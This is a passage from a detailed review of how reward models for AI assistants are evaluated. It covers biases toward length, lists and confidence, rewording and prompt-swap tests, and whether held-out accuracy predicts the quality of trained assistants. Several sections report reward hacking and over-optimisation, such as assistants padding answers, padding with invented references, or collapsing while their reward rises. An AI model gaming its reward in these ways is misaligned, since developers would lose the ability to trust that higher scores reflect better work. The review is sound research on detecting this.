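The answers differed in more than style. Concise answers to the general-knowledge questions averaged 40 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) and detailed ones more than 350, and someone who wanted an explanation might reasonably choose a full answer with one mistake over a single correct sentence. That reason is weak for mathematics, where the concise answers were also long and the incorrect ones reached the wrong result. On the Hard mathematics pairings, the best model of 2024 was right 28.4 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

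A high Hard score alone can also mislead, because a model could get one by favouring short answers. One older model, SOLAR, scored 57.5 per cent on the Easy pairings and 69.4 per cent on the Hard ones, whereas a model that judges content should score about the same on both.

### Changing one feature

Another way to separate length from quality is a counterfactual test, which edits a response so that only one feature changes and measures the change in its score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the feature's effect with the effects of rewriting.

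Three people also judged which version was better in 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. Reward models scored lists higher nearly 90 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. Without human judgements of the edited pairs, a tester could have wrongly concluded that the models were using lists as a shortcut.

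These rates measure how often a feature decides the comparison, and they can make a slight bias look severe. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A model that learned exactly this preference would score responses with jargon only 0.18 points higher. But if two edited responses differed in nothing else, the one with jargon would score higher in every pair. A tester should therefore report the change in score as well as which response scored higher.

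Removing a shortcut from a reward model can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct solutions to school mathematics problems, incorrect solutions of similar length, and padded versions of the correct solutions that were nearly three times as long. An older model barely distinguished correct from incorrect solutions at normal length, but usually scored the correct one higher once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and too often scored short incorrect solutions above padded correct ones. Three of the five models were from the Skywork-V2 series, which did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on what the extra words are, and a single test may not show whether a model generally favours longer or shorter answers.

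Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. The invented annotator at the start favoured confident answers in the same way, but the experiment can't show whether the models got this habit from annotators.

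### Changing the words but not the meaning

A rewording test changes how the responses are worded but keeps their content, so a good reward model should rank them the same way. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, in 28 ways, including paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in computer code. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original ranking partly reflected how well the models suited RewardBench's wording.

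A flaw in the mathematics questions shows how this can happen. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A random split of such data would have left this difference in layout in both halves.

They then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The results come close to the reversal in the advertising example.

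| Type of prompt | Original pairs: ordinary training | Original pairs: paraphrase penalty | Altered pairs: ordinary training | Altered pairs: paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On the original pairs, the model with the penalty was less accurate for all four types of prompt. On the altered pairs, it was more accurate for three of them. A developer who looked only at the original scores would have rejected it. The exception was safety prompts, where the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy from rewording but the model was still less accurate on both sets of pairs.

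Some rewording tests are easy to run because they don't require a correct answer. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a measure that counts a success only if a reward model ranks the candidate responses in the same order under three paraphrases. But rewording exposes a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on. A model that always scored the longest response highest could pass this test if the paraphrases left the order of lengths unchanged.

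### Hiding the prompt

How good a response is depends on the prompt it answers. If a reward model is nearly as accurate after the tester deletes the prompt, most of its accuracy must come from features of the response alone.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models still helped when they weren't given the problem. These models were trained to recognise correct mathematics, not human preferences. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. Averaged over four sets of problems, 64.4 per cent of solutions were correct without a reward model, 66.5 per cent with one, and 66.1 per cent with one that wasn't given the problem. Removing the problem therefore left about four fifths of the improvement.

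The reward model may still use the problem when it is included, since changing the numbers in the problem altered its scores more than deleting the problem did. Written solutions also tend to repeat the important facts, so the model could often infer the question from them. And an improvement of 2.1 points is too small for the exact fraction to mean much.

Swapping prompts is a better test, because the model still gets a prompt and a response, but they don't match. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each response under its own prompt and under wrong ones, and measured how far the score fell. A large fall would show that the score depends on whether a response fits its prompt, but recognising the topic is much easier than judging the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a harder version, comparing an answer that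 stays on topic with one that strays from it but may be longer or more polished.

### Prediction and explanation in simulated choices

If a reward model does about as well without the prompt, a researcher might conclude that annotators hardly considered the prompt either. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, September 2026) examined this kind of inference using simulated decision-makers whose choice rule was known exactly.

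Each simulated person chose among four options 200 times and received a reward after each choice. The options' average rewards drifted, so continued learning led to better choices. In the condition of most interest, the simulated people nearly always picked the option that looked best from their past rewards. Xie trained several models to predict the next choice, including a fine-tuned version of Meta's large language model Llama and a simple learning model that updates an option's value after each reward.

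He then gave each model one person's real past choices combined with another person's rewards. Because he knew the true rule, he could calculate how much the choice probabilities should have changed and compare this with how much each model's predictions changed.

| | Log-loss on held-out choices | Error in the response to swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

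Lower is better in both columns. Llama predicted choices far better, coming close to the true rule's 0.356, but its response to the swapped rewards was less accurate. Swapping the rewards raised the true rule's log-loss by 2.07 and Llama's by only 0.19. A researcher relying on Llama would have thought that rewards had little effect on people's choices, although they determined those choices almost entirely.

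Past choices explain the result because they stand in for rewards, as advertising stood in for quality. People return to options that have given them high rewards, so a record of their choices contains a good deal of information about those rewards. A version of Llama trained without reward data had a log-loss of 0.475, still better than that of the simple model, which was given all the rewards.

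In a second task, where people searched a map of 25 locations for high rewards, Llama was better on both measures. A model that predicts better can therefore be either a better or a worse guide to how people choose, so a researcher has to test the two separately. The simple model may have had an unfair advantage in the first task, because it updates values in the same way as the simulated people. Xie also trained Llama only once for each condition, and pairing one person's choices with another's rewards produces histories that would rarely occur naturally. Nobody knows the true rule for annotators, so the closest equivalent is to have people judge the edited responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

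### When prediction is all that is needed

Shortcuts are harmless if the reward model will only score data like its training data. In the advertising example, as long as firms keep favouring their better products, 1.5 is the best slope for forecasting sales from advertising, and the true slope gives worse forecasts. Someone estimating which of two existing responses annotators would have preferred likewise has no reason to give up a useful clue. Ebbes and colleagues limit their advice to cases where correct estimates are the main aim.

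Even choosing the highest-scoring response does not always cause problems. If the candidates come from the same AI system as the training responses, and that system's longer answers are better on average, picking a long one is reasonable. It is less reasonable if the longest answers are long because they repeat themselves.

The condition fails when something changes length without changing quality. If a firm advertises a product more without improving it, the biased model predicts 1.5 extra sales per unit of advertising, but the firm gets only 1. Similarly, a developer who instructs an assistant to write more will raise its scores by more than its answers improve. A new AI system that tends to be wordy will get credit for thoroughness it lacks. Training an assistant against the reward model also changes the responses being scored.

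Using the scores for a new purpose can also break the condition, even if the responses stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on people's ratings and used them to keep the best 30 per cent of responses from a pool covering many prompts. One version learned only how responses to the same prompt differed, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. With the larger of two network sizes, the first version was slightly more accurate on held-out pairs, at 76.1 against 75.3 per cent, but the responses it kept were rated 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Testing on pairs from a single prompt can't reveal this weakness, because it never compares responses to different prompts.

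A developer who tries to remove a shortcut from a reward model may instead shift the model's reliance to another feature, or overcorrect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish these failures from a successful correction. This holds even if the tester knows the true value of every response in the set, because two reward models can match on all of those responses and differ on others. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

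They also produced such a shift themselves by training a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence and were less often correct on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

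## Does accuracy on held-out pairs predict how well a reward model trains an assistant?

Developers usually build a reward model so that its scores can improve an assistant, through best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. Most benchmarks instead measure accuracy on held-out pairs, because this takes much less compute than training an assistant to see whether it improves. Accuracy is a good substitute only if the reward models that predict choices best also produce the best assistants.

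### Why the highest score is usually too high

Accuracy weights every held-out pair equally, and most pairs contain ordinary responses. Best-of-N sampling uses only the highest-scoring response, which may be very good or may be overrated.

Suppose an assistant writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is then the one with the largest error, and its score is too high by about 1.8 on average. With 64 responses, the figure is about 2.3.

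Choosing the response with the highest reward score does help when responses differ in quality. If true quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above the average, but half of that lead is error, so the response is only 1.25 points better than average. A perfect model would choose one that is 1.8 points better.

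Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose that 2 per cent of responses are bad but contain a trick, such as an impressive but invented reference, that makes the reward model score them above any honest response. Only about 4 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so accuracy falls only from 75 to 72 per cent. But a set of 16 responses has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one, and best-of-16 sampling will then select a bad response.

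Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the assistant learns to write more of whatever scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original assistant. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, give the standard formula for the best possible result under this penalty:

new probability of a response ∝ (old probability) × exp(score / β)

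where β is the strength of the penalty. If the trick responses score 5 points higher than all the others and β is 1, their share rises from 2 to 75 per cent. With β at 2, it rises only to 20 per cent, but the stronger penalty also holds back real improvements.

Conjoint analysts have a similar problem when they forecast demand for a product outside the range they surveyed. Suppose a laptop study covers battery lives from 4 to 8 hours, and each extra hour adds 3 points to a laptop's total. Extending the line gives a 30-hour battery 66 points more than an 8-hour one, although people who charge their laptops every night may care little about anything beyond 16 hours. Held-out tasks with batteries of 4 to 8 hours can't reveal this mistake, but software that searches for the laptop with the highest total will choose the 30-hour battery. The analyst can see that 30 hours is outside the surveyed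 range, but a developer may not notice when an assistant starts writing responses unlike any that annotators judged, because text has no list of levels to check.

Over-optimisation means improving a score at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

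### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model's benchmark results predict what people think of the assistants trained with it. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 AI systems, with votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each.

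The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with another whose rank was drawn at random, and trained Llama to favour the first by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. They put the nine assistants on Chatbot Arena alongside some unmodified models and collected 12,190 votes in six days from users who didn't know which assistants they were judging.

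| Reward model | Accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs | Arena score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

The original Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine assistants did slightly worse than the model they started from. However, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The scores imply that the best assistant would win about 56 per cent of votes against the worst. The assistant trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, came last.

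Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the assistants' scores better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, which makes sense if training exploits weaknesses. How closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 AI systems matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the assistants' scores. Training depends on judgments of individual responses, and a reward model can misjudge many of these while still ranking the systems correctly.

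The correlation of 0.77 is encouraging but imprecise, since with nine reward models the plausible range runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures across many types of prompt, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be too high, just as the highest of 16 noisy scores is. The figures in the table have a correlation of about 0.6, but it drops close to zero without the most and least accurate reward models. Dropping the extremes usually weakens a correlation, though seldom by so much.

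Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the assistants' results. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones may be of little use for comparing the good ones. Developers may also have tuned some of the models to the benchmark. The negative correlation is therefore not a reason to prefer reward models with low RewardBench scores.

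DPO is also a fairly easy test for a reward model. The reward models scored responses from the original Llama and had no further role, so the assistants couldn't learn to exploit mistakes that the reward models would make only on new kinds of response. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may place different demands on a reward model.

### Choosing from 16 responses and training on them

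*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the original benchmark harder and compares the results with best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked AI systems, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them. In most categories, the model has to choose one correct response from four. In the "ties" category, several answers are equally good, as when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a model loses marks if its scores differ more among the correct answers than between correct and wrong ones.

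Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from the format. A model that is right on 90 per cent of pairs, with independent errors, will rank one correct response above three wrong ones 73 per cent of the time. Scores have since risen from a best of 77.2 in the original paper, and *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 84.1 for an 8B model in the Skywork-V2 series.

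RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues had an assistant write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, mostly with checkable answers, and used 113 reward models to pick among them. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. A high correlation is easier to obtain with such a wide range of reward models, many of which the researchers had trained themselves, than it was with nine strong models. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had also found that tests of choosing one response from several predicted best-of-N results better than tests of judging pairs.

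For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 17 different reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Very poor reward models produced poor assistants, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, with averages near 60.

Accuracy stopped predicting how well a reward model trained the assistant when the two came from different lineages. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, while the assistant came from Tulu, which shares an older ancestor with it. These reward models often failed to improve the assistant. Results were also worse when a reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used to train the assistant. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training method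 to their own system rather than simply download the top-ranked model.

The reported results are for the best version of each assistant saved during training, over several settings. This is a sensible way to measure how much a reward model can help, but it hides any decline from training too long. The plateau might look different if every assistant had trained for the same time.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

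A reward model can rank responses correctly and still give reinforcement learning very little to work with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance. For a given prompt x, it is the variance of the scores over the responses y that the assistant itself would write:

reward variance = average of (score of y − average score)²

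Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them and on which responses the assistant is likely to produce.

The role of these distances is easiest to see in a simplified assistant that has a separate adjustable number for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities with the logit formula. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original assistant, each small step of training changes a response's number in proportion to

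(probability of the response) × (its score − average score)

Suppose two responses are equally likely and the better one scores 1 while the other scores 0. The push towards the better response is its probability times its score's lead over the average, which is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the push is 0.0025. Accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases, but the assistant initially learns 100 times more slowly in the second.

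A small push at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't. When reward variance is low, the slope of the training objective is close to zero, and so are the higher derivatives that determine how fast the slope can change. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to

(average reward variance) ^ (−1/3)

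If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result also applies to gains in true quality, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the push larger, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low reward variance if it gives similar scores to the responses the assistant writes, even if its scores vary widely on responses the assistant never writes. Assistants write different responses, so the same reward model may teach one well and another slowly.

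A reward model with low accuracy can still train an assistant quickly. For example, a reward model might give by far the highest score to the best of 100 responses and rank the other 99 in exactly the wrong order. It would be right only on the 99 pairs that include the best response, out of 4,950, so its accuracy would be 2 per cent. An assistant could learn from it quickly because nearly all the reward is for writing the best response. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can train an assistant faster than a perfectly accurate one, by any margin, provided that the assistant already writes the good response often enough to discover it. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since only the order matters. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-N results so much better than training results in RewardBench 2.

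The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judges and trained five other reward models on its judgments, varying the proportion of pairs generated by Pythia. They also moved ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other systems' responses |
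|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other systems' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the assistant much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the uncompressed ArmoRM, whose scores were used to measure improvement, was slower at first than one of the models trained to imitate it. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in the assistant's ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

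The negative correlation partly reflects the design, because it covers only six reward models, the five trained ones and the compressed version of ArmoRM, which combined perfect accuracy with low variance. High variance was not enough either. In a further experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best assistant. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Another reward model supplied the true scores, so these experiments show how training works but don't measure what people would have thought of the assistants.

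### More accurate judges and worse assistants

In 2026, several research groups again found that a better predictor could produce a worse assistant. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used judges of four sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to decide whether a science answer met a list of criteria. They measured how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o, then used each one to train the same assistant, which scored 0.232 before training.

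| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate judge produced the weakest assistant. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave many of the assistant's answers nearly the same score, close to the maximum, which would fit the theory of reward variance. They didn't change the variance alone to test this explanation, and they studied only one assistant.

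Some of a reward model's mistakes may even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mediocre response can slow training if the assistant already writes it often. Suppose an excellent response has a probability of 1 per cent and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 30 per cent and a reward of 0.8, and everything else has a reward of −1. By the formula above, the push on the mediocre response is 26 times as strong as the push on the excellent one. The assistant settles on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the assistant avoids this delay.

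Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a measure of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model still scores all the rejected responses below the assistant's average, because training is unlikely to make those responses more common. They trained four assistants with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and for some assistants accuracy was negatively correlated with improvement. The results also relied on a reward model to measure quality, although the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the assistants.

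*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind correct predictions by generative reward models, which are language models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, where they scored 88.5 and 87.9 per cent. An assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward continued to rise.

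On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 20.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For example, a model might choose a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply used bullet points. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound. This measure correlated with the results of training at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. However, they used only a handful of reward models, and the one assistant that collapsed could account for much of the difference. The measure also partly reflects agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether the explanations matched them.

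Newer benchmarks cover more situations, but accuracy on them still doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model trains an assistant. *Long-form RewardBench*, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tests whether reward models can judge whole documents and notice errors in different places. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can follow a particular user's wishes when the responses are otherwise about equally good. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, both higher than for the two older datasets in the comparison. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six reward models. If so, the differences could easily be due to chance.

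How easily a reward model can be over-optimised may matter more than small differences in its accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better assistant. With a 7B reward model, the assistant raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while a 72B model kept answer lengths much more stable and gave better results. The larger reward model did better here, unlike in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

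### Usefulness and preference recovery

Because accuracy is an imperfect guide to training, a developer who wants a good assistant might reasonably judge a reward model only by the assistant it produces. But the assistant's quality is weaker evidence that the reward model has recovered human preferences, because an assistant can improve for reasons that have little to do with what the reward model has learned about people.

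Training can improve a model even when the rewards are meaningless. Researchers have seen this with Qwen models, perhaps because training brings out abilities that the model already has. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore included random rewards when they tested their own company's judge. They trained the same small Qwen model with several different rewards and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 72.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. Training with random rewards added 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error. Training with the judge's rewards raised the score to 76.8 per cent, although the judge did not see the correct answers. Training with rewards from a program that had the answers raised it to 76.9 per cent.

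Training with random rewards gives a lower baseline and training with the answer key gives an upper one, so the comparison shows how much of the gain came from the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked the judge on the assistant's own responses throughout training. When they trained only on problems that the assistant usually failed, the judge gave the assistant's answers an average 28 per cent chance of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. A fixed test set might not have shown this overestimate. Both checks require known correct answers, which exist for mathematics but not for what people prefer in a condolence letter.

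A reward model trained mostly without human choices can also be useful. Dou and colleagues first trained theirs to tell whether two responses came from the same AI system. They then used a smaller set of human rankings to train it to identify which responses people considered closer to a good example. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares the assistant's response with a reference answer. One Llama assistant's average score on 20 tests rose from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent. The assistant may learn much of this from the reference answers, so its improvement doesn't show how well the reward model would predict preferences without them.

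A poor assistant can also come from a reward model that ranks pairs accurately. The compressed version of ArmoRM ranked every pair correctly by the experiment's standard, but the assistant trained with it improved slowly. A developer who judged this reward model only by the assistant, after a short period of training, would have rated it below models that ranked a third of Pythia's pairs wrongly.

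Training an assistant provides evidence that held-out pairs do not, because it increases the share of responses that the reward model overrates. If people still like the assistant after long training, the reward model probably has few large errors among the responses that this assistant can learn to produce, though another assistant might learn to produce different ones.

How people judge the finished assistants also matters. Frick and colleagues collected both the preference pairs and the votes on the assistants from Chatbot Arena, in the same format. A reward model that had learned those users' voting habits would therefore predict the pairs well and train an assistant that won votes. When they adjusted the assistants' scores for style, accuracy on the preference pairs predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer predicted them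 as well as before. Part of the link between accuracy on the preference pairs and success on Chatbot Arena may come from style preferences that appear in both sets of votes.

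## How can a test tell preference recovery from format fitting?

Researchers can check a reward model's scores directly when they know the preferences behind the choices. They know them in a simulation, where they set the preferences, and in an experiment where participants first learn a set of goals and then choose with those goals in mind. For people's own preferences, researchers have to compare several imperfect measurements.

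### Simulated respondents

In Chrzan's simulation, the correct model included both effects he had added to the respondents' tastes. The wrong model left out the combined effect of memory and size and assumed that the value of memory rose in a straight line. Half of the 620 simulated respondents answered 10 questions for fitting the models and 20 holdout questions for testing them. Chrzan repeatedly drew sets of questions from the 20 holdouts and counted how often the correct model had the higher hit rate and how often its lead was statistically significant.

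| Holdouts per respondent | Small effects: correct model ahead | Medium effects: correct model ahead | Medium effects: significantly ahead | Large effects: correct model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 15% | 90% |
| 5 | 57% | 87% | 31% | 97% |
| 15 | 63% | 97% | 51% | 100% |
| 20 | 68% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

With medium effects, two holdouts were enough to pick the right model three times in four, but its lead was rarely statistically significant. With small effects, two holdouts did no better than chance, and 20 did only somewhat better. Even a medium effect was quite big, adding 2 points to a tablet's utility, about the average difference between the most and least popular brands.

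The other 310 respondents answered only the test questions. For them, Chrzan compared predicted shares instead of individual choices. With 20 holdouts and medium effects, the correct model performed significantly better 92 per cent of the time.

The simulation used only one question format, and its respondents had no habits that depended on the format. It therefore shows how many holdouts it takes to find a mistake about preferences, but not how to find a habit. A researcher could add a habit to the simulation, but would have to guess how real habits work.

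### People who learn a goal

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught human participants what everything in the vehicle's world was worth before asking them to compare routes. The values included 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 for an ordinary move and 1 for a coin. The researchers then tried to work out these values from the participants' choices alone, and could check their estimates against the values they had taught.

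This requires an assumption about how people turn points into choices. They might prefer the route that has collected more points so far, or the route from which they can still reach the highest final score. Suppose one route picks up a coin but ends far from the goal, while an equally long route picks up nothing and ends beside the goal. People would choose the route with the coin under the first rule and the one beside the goal under the second.

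The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other by showing them the relevant totals, training them, or rewording the question. The table shows how often each rule predicted the choices of people steered towards it and of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | Points so far: control | Points so far: steered | Highest possible score: control | Highest possible score: steered |
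|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the totals | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people, same world | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested them in a new world | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the new world, which had a spaceship and different point values, training in the first rule still had a large effect, but training in the second had none. The researchers suspect that working out the highest possible score was too tiring, and people trained to do it did find it harder to concentrate. The second rule also left less room for improvement, because the control group already followed it 73 per cent of the time.

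A developer who saw a model's accuracy rise from 54 to 76 per cent might conclude that the training had made people's answers more informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this because they knew the true points. They estimated a reward function from each group's choices, found the best driving strategy under it, and scored that strategy with the true points.

In the original world, people trained in the first rule followed it much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices did no better than the control group's. This happened because most pairs showed two routes of three moves each, and adding the same amount to the value of every move doesn't change the difference between two such routes. The choices therefore gave little information about whether each move gains or loses points, and a vehicle that gains points by moving can score more by continuing to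 move than by finishing. Results improved when the researchers added 50 pairs in which one route reached the goal early and generated the answers from the true points.

The result was the opposite in the new world. Training in the second rule did not make people follow it more closely, yet the reward functions learned from their choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. So a better fit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better reward function. The evidence is limited because each group in the training experiments had only ten people and the researchers compared the reward functions by looking at graphs. In the original world, they also excluded 9 of 19 people from each of two groups for inattention or poor understanding, but only 1 of 11 from the third, which may have made the groups less comparable.

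Participants in the original world also rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 for the rule based on points so far and 6.3 for the rule based on the highest possible score. Some people evidently applied the points-so-far rule consistently without fully accepting it. That would matter more in a study of their own preferences than in one about points they had learned.

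A developer could adapt this test to AI responses by having annotators choose on behalf of an invented client with written priorities, such as someone who needs a correct answer and has one minute to read it. If a reward model trained on these choices favours long answers, it has not learned the client's priorities. The test would show whether the method can recover known preferences, but not what the annotators want for themselves.

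### Several traits and several methods

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, because nobody knows a person's true level of honesty or courtesy. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, assume that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They define reliability as agreement between two very similar methods, and validity as agreement between two very different methods. By these definitions, accuracy on held-out comparisons is closer to a test of reliability.

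The multitrait–multimethod design measures each of several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

One of their examples, from 1934, fails badly. Classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test of courtesy. The correlations for the other three traits were about as low. The classmates may have rated mainly their general impression of each child. The word-association test was also unreliable, which would have lowered the correlations between methods.

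For AI responses, the same reasoning gives an estimate of how much the format contributes. Suppose annotators say how much better one response is than the other, and each answer is a sum of three independent parts:

answer = preference + format effect + random error

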